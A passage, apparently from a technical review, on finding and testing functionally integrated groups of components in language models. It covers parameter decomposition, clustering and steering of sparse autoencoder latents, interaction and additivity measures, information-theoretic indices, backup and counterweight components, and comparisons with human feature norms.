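Parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrices, without a dictionary of latents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one subcomponent that outputs $u_c$ scaled by the input's dot product with $v_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

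A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and training looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on each token. A second network estimates the causal importance $g$ of every subcomponent on every token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. The output should therefore stay the same whether an unimportant subcomponent is removed, kept or scaled down. Some of the multipliers are random, and an adversarial optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens.

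The adversary helps avoid accepting a group that produces the answer only when the rest of the model is removed, a mistake that can also affect other ways of finding groups. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that predict "her" after "The princess lost". With the others removed, six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005.

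The set had to include 150 subcomponents to withstand an adversary, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. A small group that reproduces a behaviour can therefore leave out most of the parts involved.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use across the whole model, and an average token needed 205. Keeping only the needed ones raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore misses a good deal of what the model learned. Stronger adversaries could also change the output drastically by removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

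Subcomponents seem to split less than latents. In runs with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they had. Although the number in use was stable, the individual subcomponents were not very reproducible. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained with different random seeds, the best match for a subcomponent's direction had an average cosine of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders.

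### Pairs that work together in attention

In an attention layer, each token has a query, which describes what it is looking for, and each earlier token has a key, which describes what it offers. The better the two match, the more attention the later token pays to the earlier one. If a query subcomponent has activation $a_q$ and a key subcomponent has activation $a_k$, their joint contribution to an attention head's score is

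$$a_q\, a_k\, \big(u_q \cdot R_\tau u_k\big)$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the parts of their written directions that belong to that head, and $R_\tau$ accounts for the distance between the tokens. The product is zero if either activation is zero. It resembles the product terms in PolySAE, but it comes from the model's own computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its strongest distance-dependent connections are with a key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there". The query subcomponent is strongly active but usually unnecessary in "she is", whereas it is usually needed in "it is" and "there is". Its importance therefore depends on whether one of those key subcomponents is present, which is close to the sense of "functionally integrated" based on joint effect.

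The inner product alone doesn't show whether a pair normally raises or lowers attention, because that also depends on the signs of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used text to find the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation.

### Merging subcomponents by description length

A single rank-one piece is often too small to be a whole mechanism, and each belongs to only one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore clustered the subcomponents across matrices. They used minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that takes the least information to write down. For a division into $k$ groups, they minimised

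$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which the model needs at least one member of group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name one of the $k$ groups. It favours merging subcomponents that the model needs on the same tokens, because one name can then replace two. The term $\alpha r_i$ is the length of the description of everything inside the group, counted each time the model uses any of it. It discourages groups whose members the model often needs separately.

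Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two subcomponents, each in its own group, are needed on 100 tokens each. Ignoring the small saving from having one group fewer to choose from, the costs are:

| Tokens that need both | Cost with $\alpha = 1$ | Cost with $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90, merged | 1,320 | 3,300 |
| 50, merged | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| 0, merged | 2,400 | 6,000 |
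| Any number, kept separate | 2,200 | 4,000 |

Merging is worthwhile once both are needed on the same 17 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, or the same 67 with $\alpha = 10$. Group size therefore depends strongly on $\alpha$, which Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune carefully.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks pairs at random but strongly favours those that lower the objective most, which helps it avoid getting stuck with poor early choices. Merging continues until one group is left. The researchers then use the groups from the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

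The cost depends only on which subcomponents the model needs on the same tokens, not on $u_c$ or $v_c$. So although the units come from the weights, the grouping is a form of co-activation. This is better than counting which latents are on, because a subcomponent is included only when the model's output depends on it. But it can't show that two parts depend on each other, and neither can Shilov and colleagues' counts of neurons that mattered for the same prediction.

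Some groups span several layers. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and 158 subcomponents remain after pruning with an adversary. One group has three subcomponents that respond mainly to left angle brackets, one from the first layer that carries information about the opening bracket and two from the next layer. Another group has four members that respond to angle brackets, curly braces, opening quotation marks and the start of links. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups elsewhere, because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

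The clustering would probably miss the linking-verb pairs. The model needs the query subcomponent at "is" and the key subcomponent at "it", but the clustering counts only joint use at the same token. The two subcomponents would therefore look unrelated, even though their connection is clear from the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues also roughly estimated how much subcomponents interact inside the MLPs. They multiplied a measure of how much two subcomponents feed the same neurons by a measure of how often both are important and strongly active. Many of the high scores were for pairs in the same group, and many others involved a few subcomponents that scored highly with almost everything. The result is encouraging but partly circular, because the clustering had already grouped subcomponents that are important together. A cleaner test would compare only the overlap in neurons, between pairs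 in the same group and other pairs.

### Following columns through later layers

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, used the columns of the weight matrices as they are. A column is the direction that one input to the matrix writes, and later layers can change its effect before it reaches the output. For each column $w_i$, they calculated

$$r_i = W_U\, \bar{J}\, w_i$$

where $\bar{J}$ estimates how small changes at that point affect the model's final vector, averaged over a set of prompts, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result gives each word or word fragment a positive or negative score. Liu and Deng's output comparison skips the later layers, which amounts to assuming that they pass the direction on unchanged.

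Cui and colleagues sorted the columns of each matrix into 32 groups with similar scores. A group in the MLPs of Mistral 7B promotes "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" at one end of its scale and "grade" at the other. Another promotes "display", "entertainment" and "Choice" at one end, a set that is harder to interpret.

The scores predicted whether small changes would raise or lower a token's score with 98% agreement across cases from nine models. But an average can hide effects that change direction between prompts, and a correct prediction for one column doesn't show that its group works together. Cui and colleagues also edited weights in 21 models and shifted the probabilities of chosen words as predicted. They selected weights connected to a concept, so the edits didn't test the 32 groups.

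They also measured the error from replacing each column with its group's average. Across 48 models, this error had a rank correlation of 0.904 with benchmark performance, so the groups fitted the weights less tightly in more capable models. Model size could explain part of this, since 32 groups would probably summarise a larger matrix less well. The correlation describes whole models, so it isn't evidence that any particular group is a unit.

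### What weights add to co-activation

All these methods still rely on activations somewhere. Virtual weights connect latents from a dictionary trained on activations, parameter decomposition needs text to learn which subcomponents matter, and DV-Lens averages over prompts. A mechanism that the model never uses on the sampled text could easily be missing from the results.

But weights do contain information that co-activation lacks. In the earlier example with six latents, co-firing and similarity would both keep C and D apart, but each has a weight of 1 to the unit that computes R, which shows their shared role. The two weights still match after the correction for interference. R is active on 200 tokens, and C and D are each active on half of them, so both corrected weights are 0.5.

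Weights can even reveal a joint effect if the thresholds are also known, as they are for the unit that responds only when E and F are both on. But in a real model, the effects of two latents pass through thousands of such units and several attention layers, so researchers usually have to change the latents and measure what happens.

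## Testing whether a group acts as a unit

The simplest test of a group is to change all its latents at once and see how the model's answer changes. Deng and colleagues did this in hundreds of cases with the clusters they had built from co-activation.

### Steering with whole groups

To build these clusters, Deng and colleagues used only the five most active latents on each token in every layer. They linked two latents if their activations correlated above 0.9, and dropped latents with an activation density above 0.01.

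The correlation threshold is less strict than it sounds. If two latents are active only on the same token of the prompt, such as "China", their correlation is exactly 1. Many links may therefore only mean that two latents responded to the same token.

The researchers next set each group to zero and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect. On a prompt about China's capital, removing the China group changed the model's top answer from Beijing (97%) to Madrid (39%). Warsaw and Rome came next, so the model still named capitals. When the researchers removed the capital group instead, no word had a probability much above 12%, and the top candidates included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

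To steer the model, they removed the group for something in the prompt and raised every latent in another group by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. A change of concept succeeded if, for example, the model answered a question about China with the fact for Nigeria. A change of relation succeeded if it answered a question about a capital with the currency. The tests covered three facts about each of ten countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs:

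| Task | New concept | New relation | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked, so the 23% comes entirely from first letters (81%) and capitalisation (31%). Deng and colleagues suggest that a group can easily promote the words of one language or the names of cities, but that no fixed set of words counts as synonyms. Some groups also represented something other than their label. When the researchers steered the past tense of "break" and "hide" towards "sink", the model wrote "sought" and "slid", so the group for "sink" may partly stand for words that begin with s.

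The researchers found the groups on prompts that included three worked examples, and the successes carried over to plain questions. But they picked the groups by hand and chose the steering strengths that gave the highest success rates in the table. For new countries, success fell from 96% at a strength of 0.10 to 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25.

Deng and colleagues also compared the groups with single latents. When they used only the most influential latent for each country and fact, the three success rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%. Using the whole groups raised these rates by 10 to 15 percentage points. Some of that gain may occur because raising dozens of latents changes the activations more than raising one does.

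Removing a group should also leave unrelated abilities intact. With groups from the country task removed, the model still correctly answered all the questions about other country facts and verbs, and 93% of those about translation. Removing groups from the verb task lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%, so those groups seem to contain latents that the model also needs for other tasks.

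A stricter control is to remove other latents that are just as active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used this control for latents involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, removing nine selected latents lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that activated about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

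These results show that changing certain sets of latents is enough to redirect or disrupt an answer. Like the suppression tests on supernodes, they don't show that the members of a set interact.

### Interaction between two latents

To find out whether two latents interact, researchers need four measurements of the output: with both latents, with each one alone and with neither. If $v$ is the output, then

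$$\text{interaction} = v(A, B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) borrows names from electronics for three common patterns. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. With invented numbers, they look like this:

| | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
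|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Latents E and F in the six-latent example form an AND gate, and C and D form an ADDER. Removing both inputs causes a drop of 2 in every row, so a test that removes the whole group can't distinguish the three patterns.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* looked for these gates among the components that help a model finish a sentence with the right name. The inputs to AND gates almost always came from components with different functions. OR gates usually linked components in nearby layers, while ADDERs spanned the longest distances. If latents follow the same pattern, grouping them by similarity would tend to miss the AND gates, whose inputs depend on each other most.

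The size and even the sign of an interaction depend on how we measure the output. Suppose two latents each add 2 to the logit gap between the right answer and the only alternative, so their interaction on that scale is 0. On a prompt where the gap starts at 0, the probability of the right answer is 0.50 with neither latent, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The interaction in probability is then −0.28, and the pair could be mistaken for an OR gate. On a prompt where the gap starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, so the interaction is +0.28 and the same pair could be mistaken for an AND gate.

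Prediction loss has the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contribution of each of 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B into two orthogonal parts. Summed over the latents, removing one part raised the loss by 0.56 and removing the other raised it by 2.35, a total of 2.91. Removing the whole contributions raised it by only 2.68. Logit differences are usually better for measuring interactions because they don't level off as predictions become more certain.

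### Predicting joint effects from separate ones

A set of 16 latents has 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets, so measuring every combination on many prompts would take too long. Ma and colleagues sample the subsets instead. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active SAE latents at one layer and token, keep a random subset and remove the rest. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then fit the output with one number per latent:

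$$v(K) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in K} \theta_i$$

Here $K$ is the set of latents they keep, and $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of latent $i$. They fit the numbers on 256 subsets and test them on another 128. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that the fit leaves unexplained:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\text{average squared error of the fit}}{\text{variance of } v(K)}$$

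A residual of 0.05 means that adding up separate effects explains 95% of the variation. Unlike PolySAE's product terms, the measure includes interactions that arise in later layers.

Ma and colleagues applied this to six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the layers in their main comparison, the typical residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the separate effects predicted most of the joint effect.

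The rest of the model might simply be close to linear at these layers, in which case any way of dividing up the activation would give a low residual. To check, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. They chose the mixtures by a random rotation that kept the total the same and covered the same directions in activation space. These are four of the 18 comparisons:

| Model and behaviour | Residual for latents | Residual for mixtures |
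|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than comparisons | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 3 4B, choosing the right name | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B, greater-than comparisons | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The latents had the lower residual in all 18 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. This is some of the best evidence that SAE latents are more than an arbitrary way of dividing up activations, because their effects on the model's later layers are more separable than those of the mixtures.

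Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs further raised the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new subsets, from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-way terms helped less, so the gain came from the pairs and not just from fitting more parameters.

The residual was usually higher in earlier layers. For fact recall in Mistral, it was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. It fell similarly for the random mixtures in most cases, so the drop occurs partly because fewer layers remain in which contributions can combine.

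Steering in several layers at once was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama, each in a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of them. The residual was 0.64 with separate effects and 0.39 when pairs were included. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer becomes right or wrong, which probably adds to the residual. Still, choosing a combination by testing each direction alone would often give a poor result.

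A low residual doesn't rule out strong interactions between particular latents. The two inputs to an AND gate depend on each other completely, but the gate on its own has a residual of only 0.33, because the best fit gives each input half the credit. If we add 14 latents that each contribute 1 without interacting, the residual for all 16 falls to 0.06, within the range that Ma and colleagues found.

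The test also covers only one layer and one token, so it couldn't detect the attention pairs in which one subcomponent is active on "is" and the other on "it", or a backup that becomes active only after another part fails. Because the researchers chose the latents by activation, they didn't test whether interacting latents belong to the same group. The same method could test this by comparing pairs inside a proposed group with pairs that cross its boundary. If the group is integrated, the interactions inside it should be larger.

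### The cluster index

Neuroscientists have also tried to find integrated groups from recordings of activity, without intervening. In the 1990s, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed the cluster index for groups that are closely coordinated inside and exchange little information with the rest of the brain. D'Addese, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Information-Theoretic Detection of Dynamical Organization in Complex Systems*, define it as

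$$C(G) = \frac{I(G)}{M(G)}, \qquad I(G) = \sum_{i \in G} H(i) - H(G), \qquad M(G) = H(G) + H(\text{rest}) - H(\text{all})$$

$H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a state. The numerator, called integration, is the number of bits saved by recording the members of group $G$ together instead of separately. It is 0 if the members are independent. The denominator is the information the group shares with the rest.

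The index depends on the size of the group, so researchers have to compare each group with others of the same size in a system without any organisation. Its denominator can be the same for a group that shares a little information with every other unit and one that shares a lot with a single unit, even though the second group is probably incomplete. Checking every possible group also becomes harder as the system grows, because the number of groups doubles with each added unit.

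D'Addese and colleagues therefore drop the denominator and convert the integration into a standard score. For $k$ units that are either on or off, observed $n$ times, the score is

$$z = \frac{2n \ln 2 \cdot I(G) - d}{\sqrt{2d}}, \qquad d = 2^k - k - 1$$

with $I(G)$ in bits. They usually stop looking for groups when the highest score falls below 3. Over the 1,000 tokens of the six-latent example, the scores are:

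| Pair | Integration (bits) | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, always on together | 0.469 | 459 | 0 |
| C and D, never on together | 0.016 | 15 | 0 |
| E and F, on independently | 0 | −0.7 | 2 |

The score is high for A and B and for C and D, but low for E and F, the only pair that interacts, because E's activity doesn't predict F's. On real text, the scores would also be too high, because the formula assumes independent observations and neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

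Hidaka and Oizumi (2018), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, describe a related method that splits a whole system of units into the two parts that share the least information. They estimate that trying every split of 40 units would take about 123 days. Their algorithm took about a second for 40 units and under three hours for 1,000.

Neither study analysed language models. D'Addese and colleagues mainly used simulated chemical reactions, while Hidaka and Oizumi used artificial data and simulated oscillators. Hidaka and Oizumi's method also assumes that the data are normally distributed, which SAE activations are not. Even with a better estimate of the information, the method might just separate one rare latent from all the others, because separating a latent can't lose more information than the latent's entropy. For a latent that is active on 0.25%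 of tokens, that is only 0.025 bits.

### Synergy and redundancy

One way to make such measures more relevant to function is to ask what the units jointly reveal about something else, such as an output. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

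Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Depth perception with two eyes is a standard example of synergy, since comparing the two images reveals depth that neither image contains.

Only three equations relate these four quantities. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers therefore have to choose a definition for one part, and that no definition suits every case. A common choice sets the redundant part to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide separately.

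The choice of redundancy definition can change the measured synergy substantially. In the six-latent example, E and F together provide 0.081 bits about whether output S is active, and each provides 0.034 bits alone. Under the common definition, 0.034 bits are redundant and 0.047 are synergistic. But E and F are independent, so it is odd to say that they repeat each other. If we set their redundancy to 0, the synergy falls to 0.013 bits. The interaction between E and F is 2 under both definitions.

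A feature can also carry information about an output without affecting it. Suppose features A and B are always active together, and A affects output P but B doesn't. B carries the same information about P as A, so the decomposition counts all of that information as redundant. Removing A would show that B can't replace it.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this decomposition to language models. Their units were attention heads and, in one model, experts (alternative MLPs, only a few of which process each token). They recorded the length of every unit's output vector while each model wrote 100-token answers. They then measured how well the recent activity of each pair of units predicted the pair's next activity, and ranked the units by how much synergy exceeded redundancy.

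Middle layers were mostly synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

The researchers also switched units off, and the models' output changed more when they started with the most synergistic units than when they went in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to redundant or random heads did. In a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads improved mathematics scores more than training the redundant half or a random half. With ordinary training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no such difference.

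These interventions show that the synergistic units matter, but they are weaker evidence that the units work jointly. The synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, while the random ones came from the whole model, so middle layers might simply be more important for these tasks. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. The researchers also ranked individual heads by their average over all partners, and didn't test whether removing a synergistic pair does more or less damage than you would predict from removing each head alone.

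The results don't apply directly to latents. A head's output is a vector that can carry many features at once, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only its length. They also left out ordinary MLPs. Riedl and Rosas note that the method detects synergy only between pairs, because the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more units. Testing a group of 20 latents would require a similar shortcut.

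### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy makes members of a group hard to find, because removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other remains. *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows this in the eleven heads that help GPT-2 small pick the right name. Three of them contribute most, but removing all three lowers the model's margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because the other eight are backups that compensate for most of the loss. A researcher who removed only the three main heads might conclude that they hardly matter.

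The remedy is to remove the main heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. If we draw one backup and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that no score based on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone, all measured in the intact model, can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

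The increase was specific to the main heads. When the researchers first removed three other heads whose removal caused similar damage, the method did worse than chance at finding the backups. When they removed the main heads but kept the outputs of the heads they had found at their original values, the margin fell sharply. So the heads they had found do much of the compensating, which makes them part of the group even though they do little in the intact model.

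In other cases, a component that looks like a backup was working against the first component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such a component a counterweight. Suppose an early component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later one reads its signal and subtracts a quarter of it, so the total is 3. If we remove the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 3 instead of 4, which makes it look as if the later component compensated for part of the loss.

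Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from their values on the original statement to their values on its opposite, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these contributions, 68 changed reliably along a straight line, rather than suddenly, as would be expected of a backup that switches on when the signal disappears. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights.

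The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because the researchers looked only at components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But in GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed straight lines, and all seven were counterweights. So at least some of the backups in that well-known example may not have been dormant.

Counterweights make it harder to measure interaction across layers. In the example, removing the earlier component alone lowers the score by 3, removing the later one alone raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. The separate losses add up to 2, so the joint loss is 1 larger, and the components seem to interact although every step is linear. To distinguish this effect from a real interaction, we can hold the later component at its original activation while removing the earlier one. The separate losses are then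 4 and −1, which add up to the joint loss of 3. Deng and colleagues' groups span many layers, so a test of their members would need this precaution.

### Interventions outside the normal range

All these tests can put a model into a state that ordinary text never produces, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Zero is a normal value for an SAE latent, which is off on most tokens, but a neuron or head may never be at zero. According to Ahmad and colleagues, setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, removes a different amount of the relevant signal on every prompt. The straight-line relationships they found held only within the range of values that the statements produced, and the response levelled off beyond it.

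Values that are normal on their own can be abnormal together. Suppose a model's activations lie on a circle, like those for the days of the week. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), neither of which is on the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) includes a proof that such swaps always produce normal activations only if the normal activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

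Steering causes the same problem when the normal activations follow a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared two ways of moving a model between predictions with different averages. Moving in a straight line pushed the predictions far from the intended kind of distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer. Raising every latent in a group by the same fraction of its maximum also moves the activations in a straight line, which may be why success in Deng and colleagues' tests fell so quickly at higher strengths.

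As a control, researchers can add random vectors of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this to check that the chosen direction, rather than a general disturbance to the model, changes the output language. Researchers testing for interactions can also repeat the test with smaller changes. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, so full removal makes latents look less additive than they are when the model is near its normal state.

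### Testing on new prompts

A group can also pass a test because researchers chose it using the same prompts. With thousands of latents to choose from, some set will change almost any answer. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured a related problem for circuits, using 100 prompts to find each circuit and separate ones to test it. Researchers often prefer the circuit whose output matches the full model's most closely, but this rule sometimes favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts. In one set of comparisons, when the rule favoured the worse circuit, that circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

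Testing a group on new wording matters as much as testing it on new examples, because the group may lack latents that represent the same thing in other contexts, as with "during". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a pair of redundant latents that were active 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, a Jaccard coefficient of 0.019. A group with only one of them could pass every test on prompts like the original ones and have no effect where only the other is active.

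## Where the comparison with feature norms holds and fails

Ablation, distinctiveness and correlation all have counterparts in psychology. For ablation, the counterpart is a task in which Sloman and colleagues asked people to imagine a robin without one of its properties. Neither field has adopted this analogy as a method, but it helps to show which findings about listed properties might carry over to latents.

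### Matching the measures

| For listed properties | Closest equivalent for latents | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | Low activation density | The same count on a different scale |
| Correlation between two properties | Phi | The same formula |
| Correlational strength of a concept | Average phi between the latents active on a token | The same idea applied to different rows |
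| Centrality | Effect of ablation | A similar question with different evidence |

If a share $d$ of $N$ concepts has a property, the property's distinctiveness is $1/(dN)$. In the table of six concepts, half have wings, so the distinctiveness of wings is 1/3. Adding six more concepts with the same mix of properties would leave the share with wings at half but lower the distinctiveness to 1/6. Density is therefore better for comparing samples of different sizes.

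The average density of an SAE's latents depends on the width of the dictionary, because it is the number of latents active per token divided by the total number of latents. If 64 are active per token, the average density is 0.39% with 16,384 latents and 0.10% with 65,536, whatever the text contains.

People who compile norms face a milder version of this problem when they decide how finely to divide the answers. McRae and colleagues counted "has wheels" whenever someone listed "has four wheels", which keeps the count for the general property complete. Absorption instead lowers the general latent's density, so the feature looks more distinctive than it is.

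Low density also doesn't make a latent more important. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were artifacts. When they removed the subspace that these latents cover and retrained the SAEs, fewer new dense latents appeared, so the density seems to come from the model's own activations. Dense latents may resemble shared properties such as "has eyes", which aren't distinctive but help people decide whether something is alive. A rule that drops common latents, like the limit of 0.01 that Deng and colleagues used, could remove such features.

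The closest match to centrality may be the influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs. It follows a latent's effect through all later latents that depend on it, much as Sloman and colleagues' calculation passes centrality back from dependent properties. However, centrality comes from people's judgements about robins in general, while a latent's influence applies to one prompt. Ablating a latent that has a backup can also have almost no effect, even though much depends on the pair.

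Interaction has no counterpart in the norms, because a table of counts can't show whether two properties affect a judgement jointly.

### Different rows and columns

Feature norms have a row for each concept, while a model's activation data have a row for each token or stretch of text, so a correlation means something different in each. "Lays eggs" and "has a red breast" both belong in the robin's row even if no sentence mentions both. In a passage about a nest, the word "robin" might activate a latent for eggs but not one for the red breast.

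We could build a more comparable table by averaging each latent's activation over many mentions of "robin". But Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective switches off many of a noun's latents, so the averages would depend on the sentences we chose. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) starts from the norms instead, using three sets of them to train mappings from a model's word vectors to human properties. This gives each use of a word its own row, which varies with context, but the columns can contain only properties that the norms include.

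The properties in feature norms are the ones people choose to mention. *Feature2Vec* (2019) describes a system that predicts properties for new concepts, and points out that a prediction missing from the norms may still be true. The available properties also depend on which concepts the participants saw. Language models asked to list properties, by contrast, list more than a typical person knows and often invent some, as Suresh and colleagues note in their work on NOVA.

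Many latents respond to things that nobody would list as properties of a concept. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about "growing grim". In a small model's SAE, four latents account for nearly all the activity on this word. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that come before "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. People asked to list the properties of growing would be unlikely to mention the "-ing" ending or a following "me" or "myself".

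A listed property also has a name before anyone counts it, so if researchers wrongly merge two answers, they change the property's counts and distinctiveness. A latent has activations before it has a label, so a wrong label doesn't change its density but can mislead anyone who compares it with a listed property. For example, the automatic label of the body latent describes physical actions and states involving force or effort, but according to Grindrod, its strongest examples are about body parts, such as knees flexing and nostrils flaring.

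Statistics computed from feature norms and from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features both change with the sample. Researchers collecting norms can keep the concepts and properties fixed while asking new people, but retraining an SAE can change the features.

### Properties that vary together

Feature norms have a column for each property, but a network doesn't need a separate unit for each one. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast local representations, where one unit stands for one thing, with distributed ones, where each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

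*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) considers networks whose variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a subject. Researchers often call these microfeatures. Feature norms list only properties that people can put into words, so if Smolensky is right about a network, we shouldn't expect its units to match the columns of a norm table.

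Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008) summarises their theory of how such networks learn about animals, plants and other things. A central idea is coherent covariation, in which sets of properties that go together across many things, such as wings, feathers and flight, shape the representation more than properties that vary alone. In their simulations, a network learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last.

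In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out why this happens in a simpler network. Its input $x$ identifies a thing, a hidden layer computes $h = W_1 x$, and the output $\hat{y} = W_2 h$ predicts the thing's properties. The network has no thresholds, so everything it computes is linear.

What the network learns depends on the table of things and properties, which singular value decomposition splits into modes:

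$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^\top$$

Each mode $\alpha$ pairs a pattern of properties $u^\alpha$ with a pattern of things $v^\alpha$, and its singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. The table of six concepts has four modes:

| Singular value | Weights of properties | Weights of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Wings 0.74, flies 0.59, red breast 0.33 | Robin 0.74, sparrow 0.59, penguin 0.33 |
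| 1.41 | Handle 1 | Hammer 0.71, saw 0.71 |
| 0.80 | Wings 0.59, flies −0.33, red breast −0.74 | Penguin 0.74, sparrow 0.33, robin −0.59 |
| 0.55 | Wings 0.33, flies −0.74, red breast 0.59 | Penguin 0.59, robin 0.33, sparrow −0.74 |

The strongest mode mixes wings, flying and a red breast, so the network first learns a pattern of covariation, roughly "bird", rather than any single property. The weights of the concepts also measure typicality, with the robin as the most typical bird and the penguin as the least.

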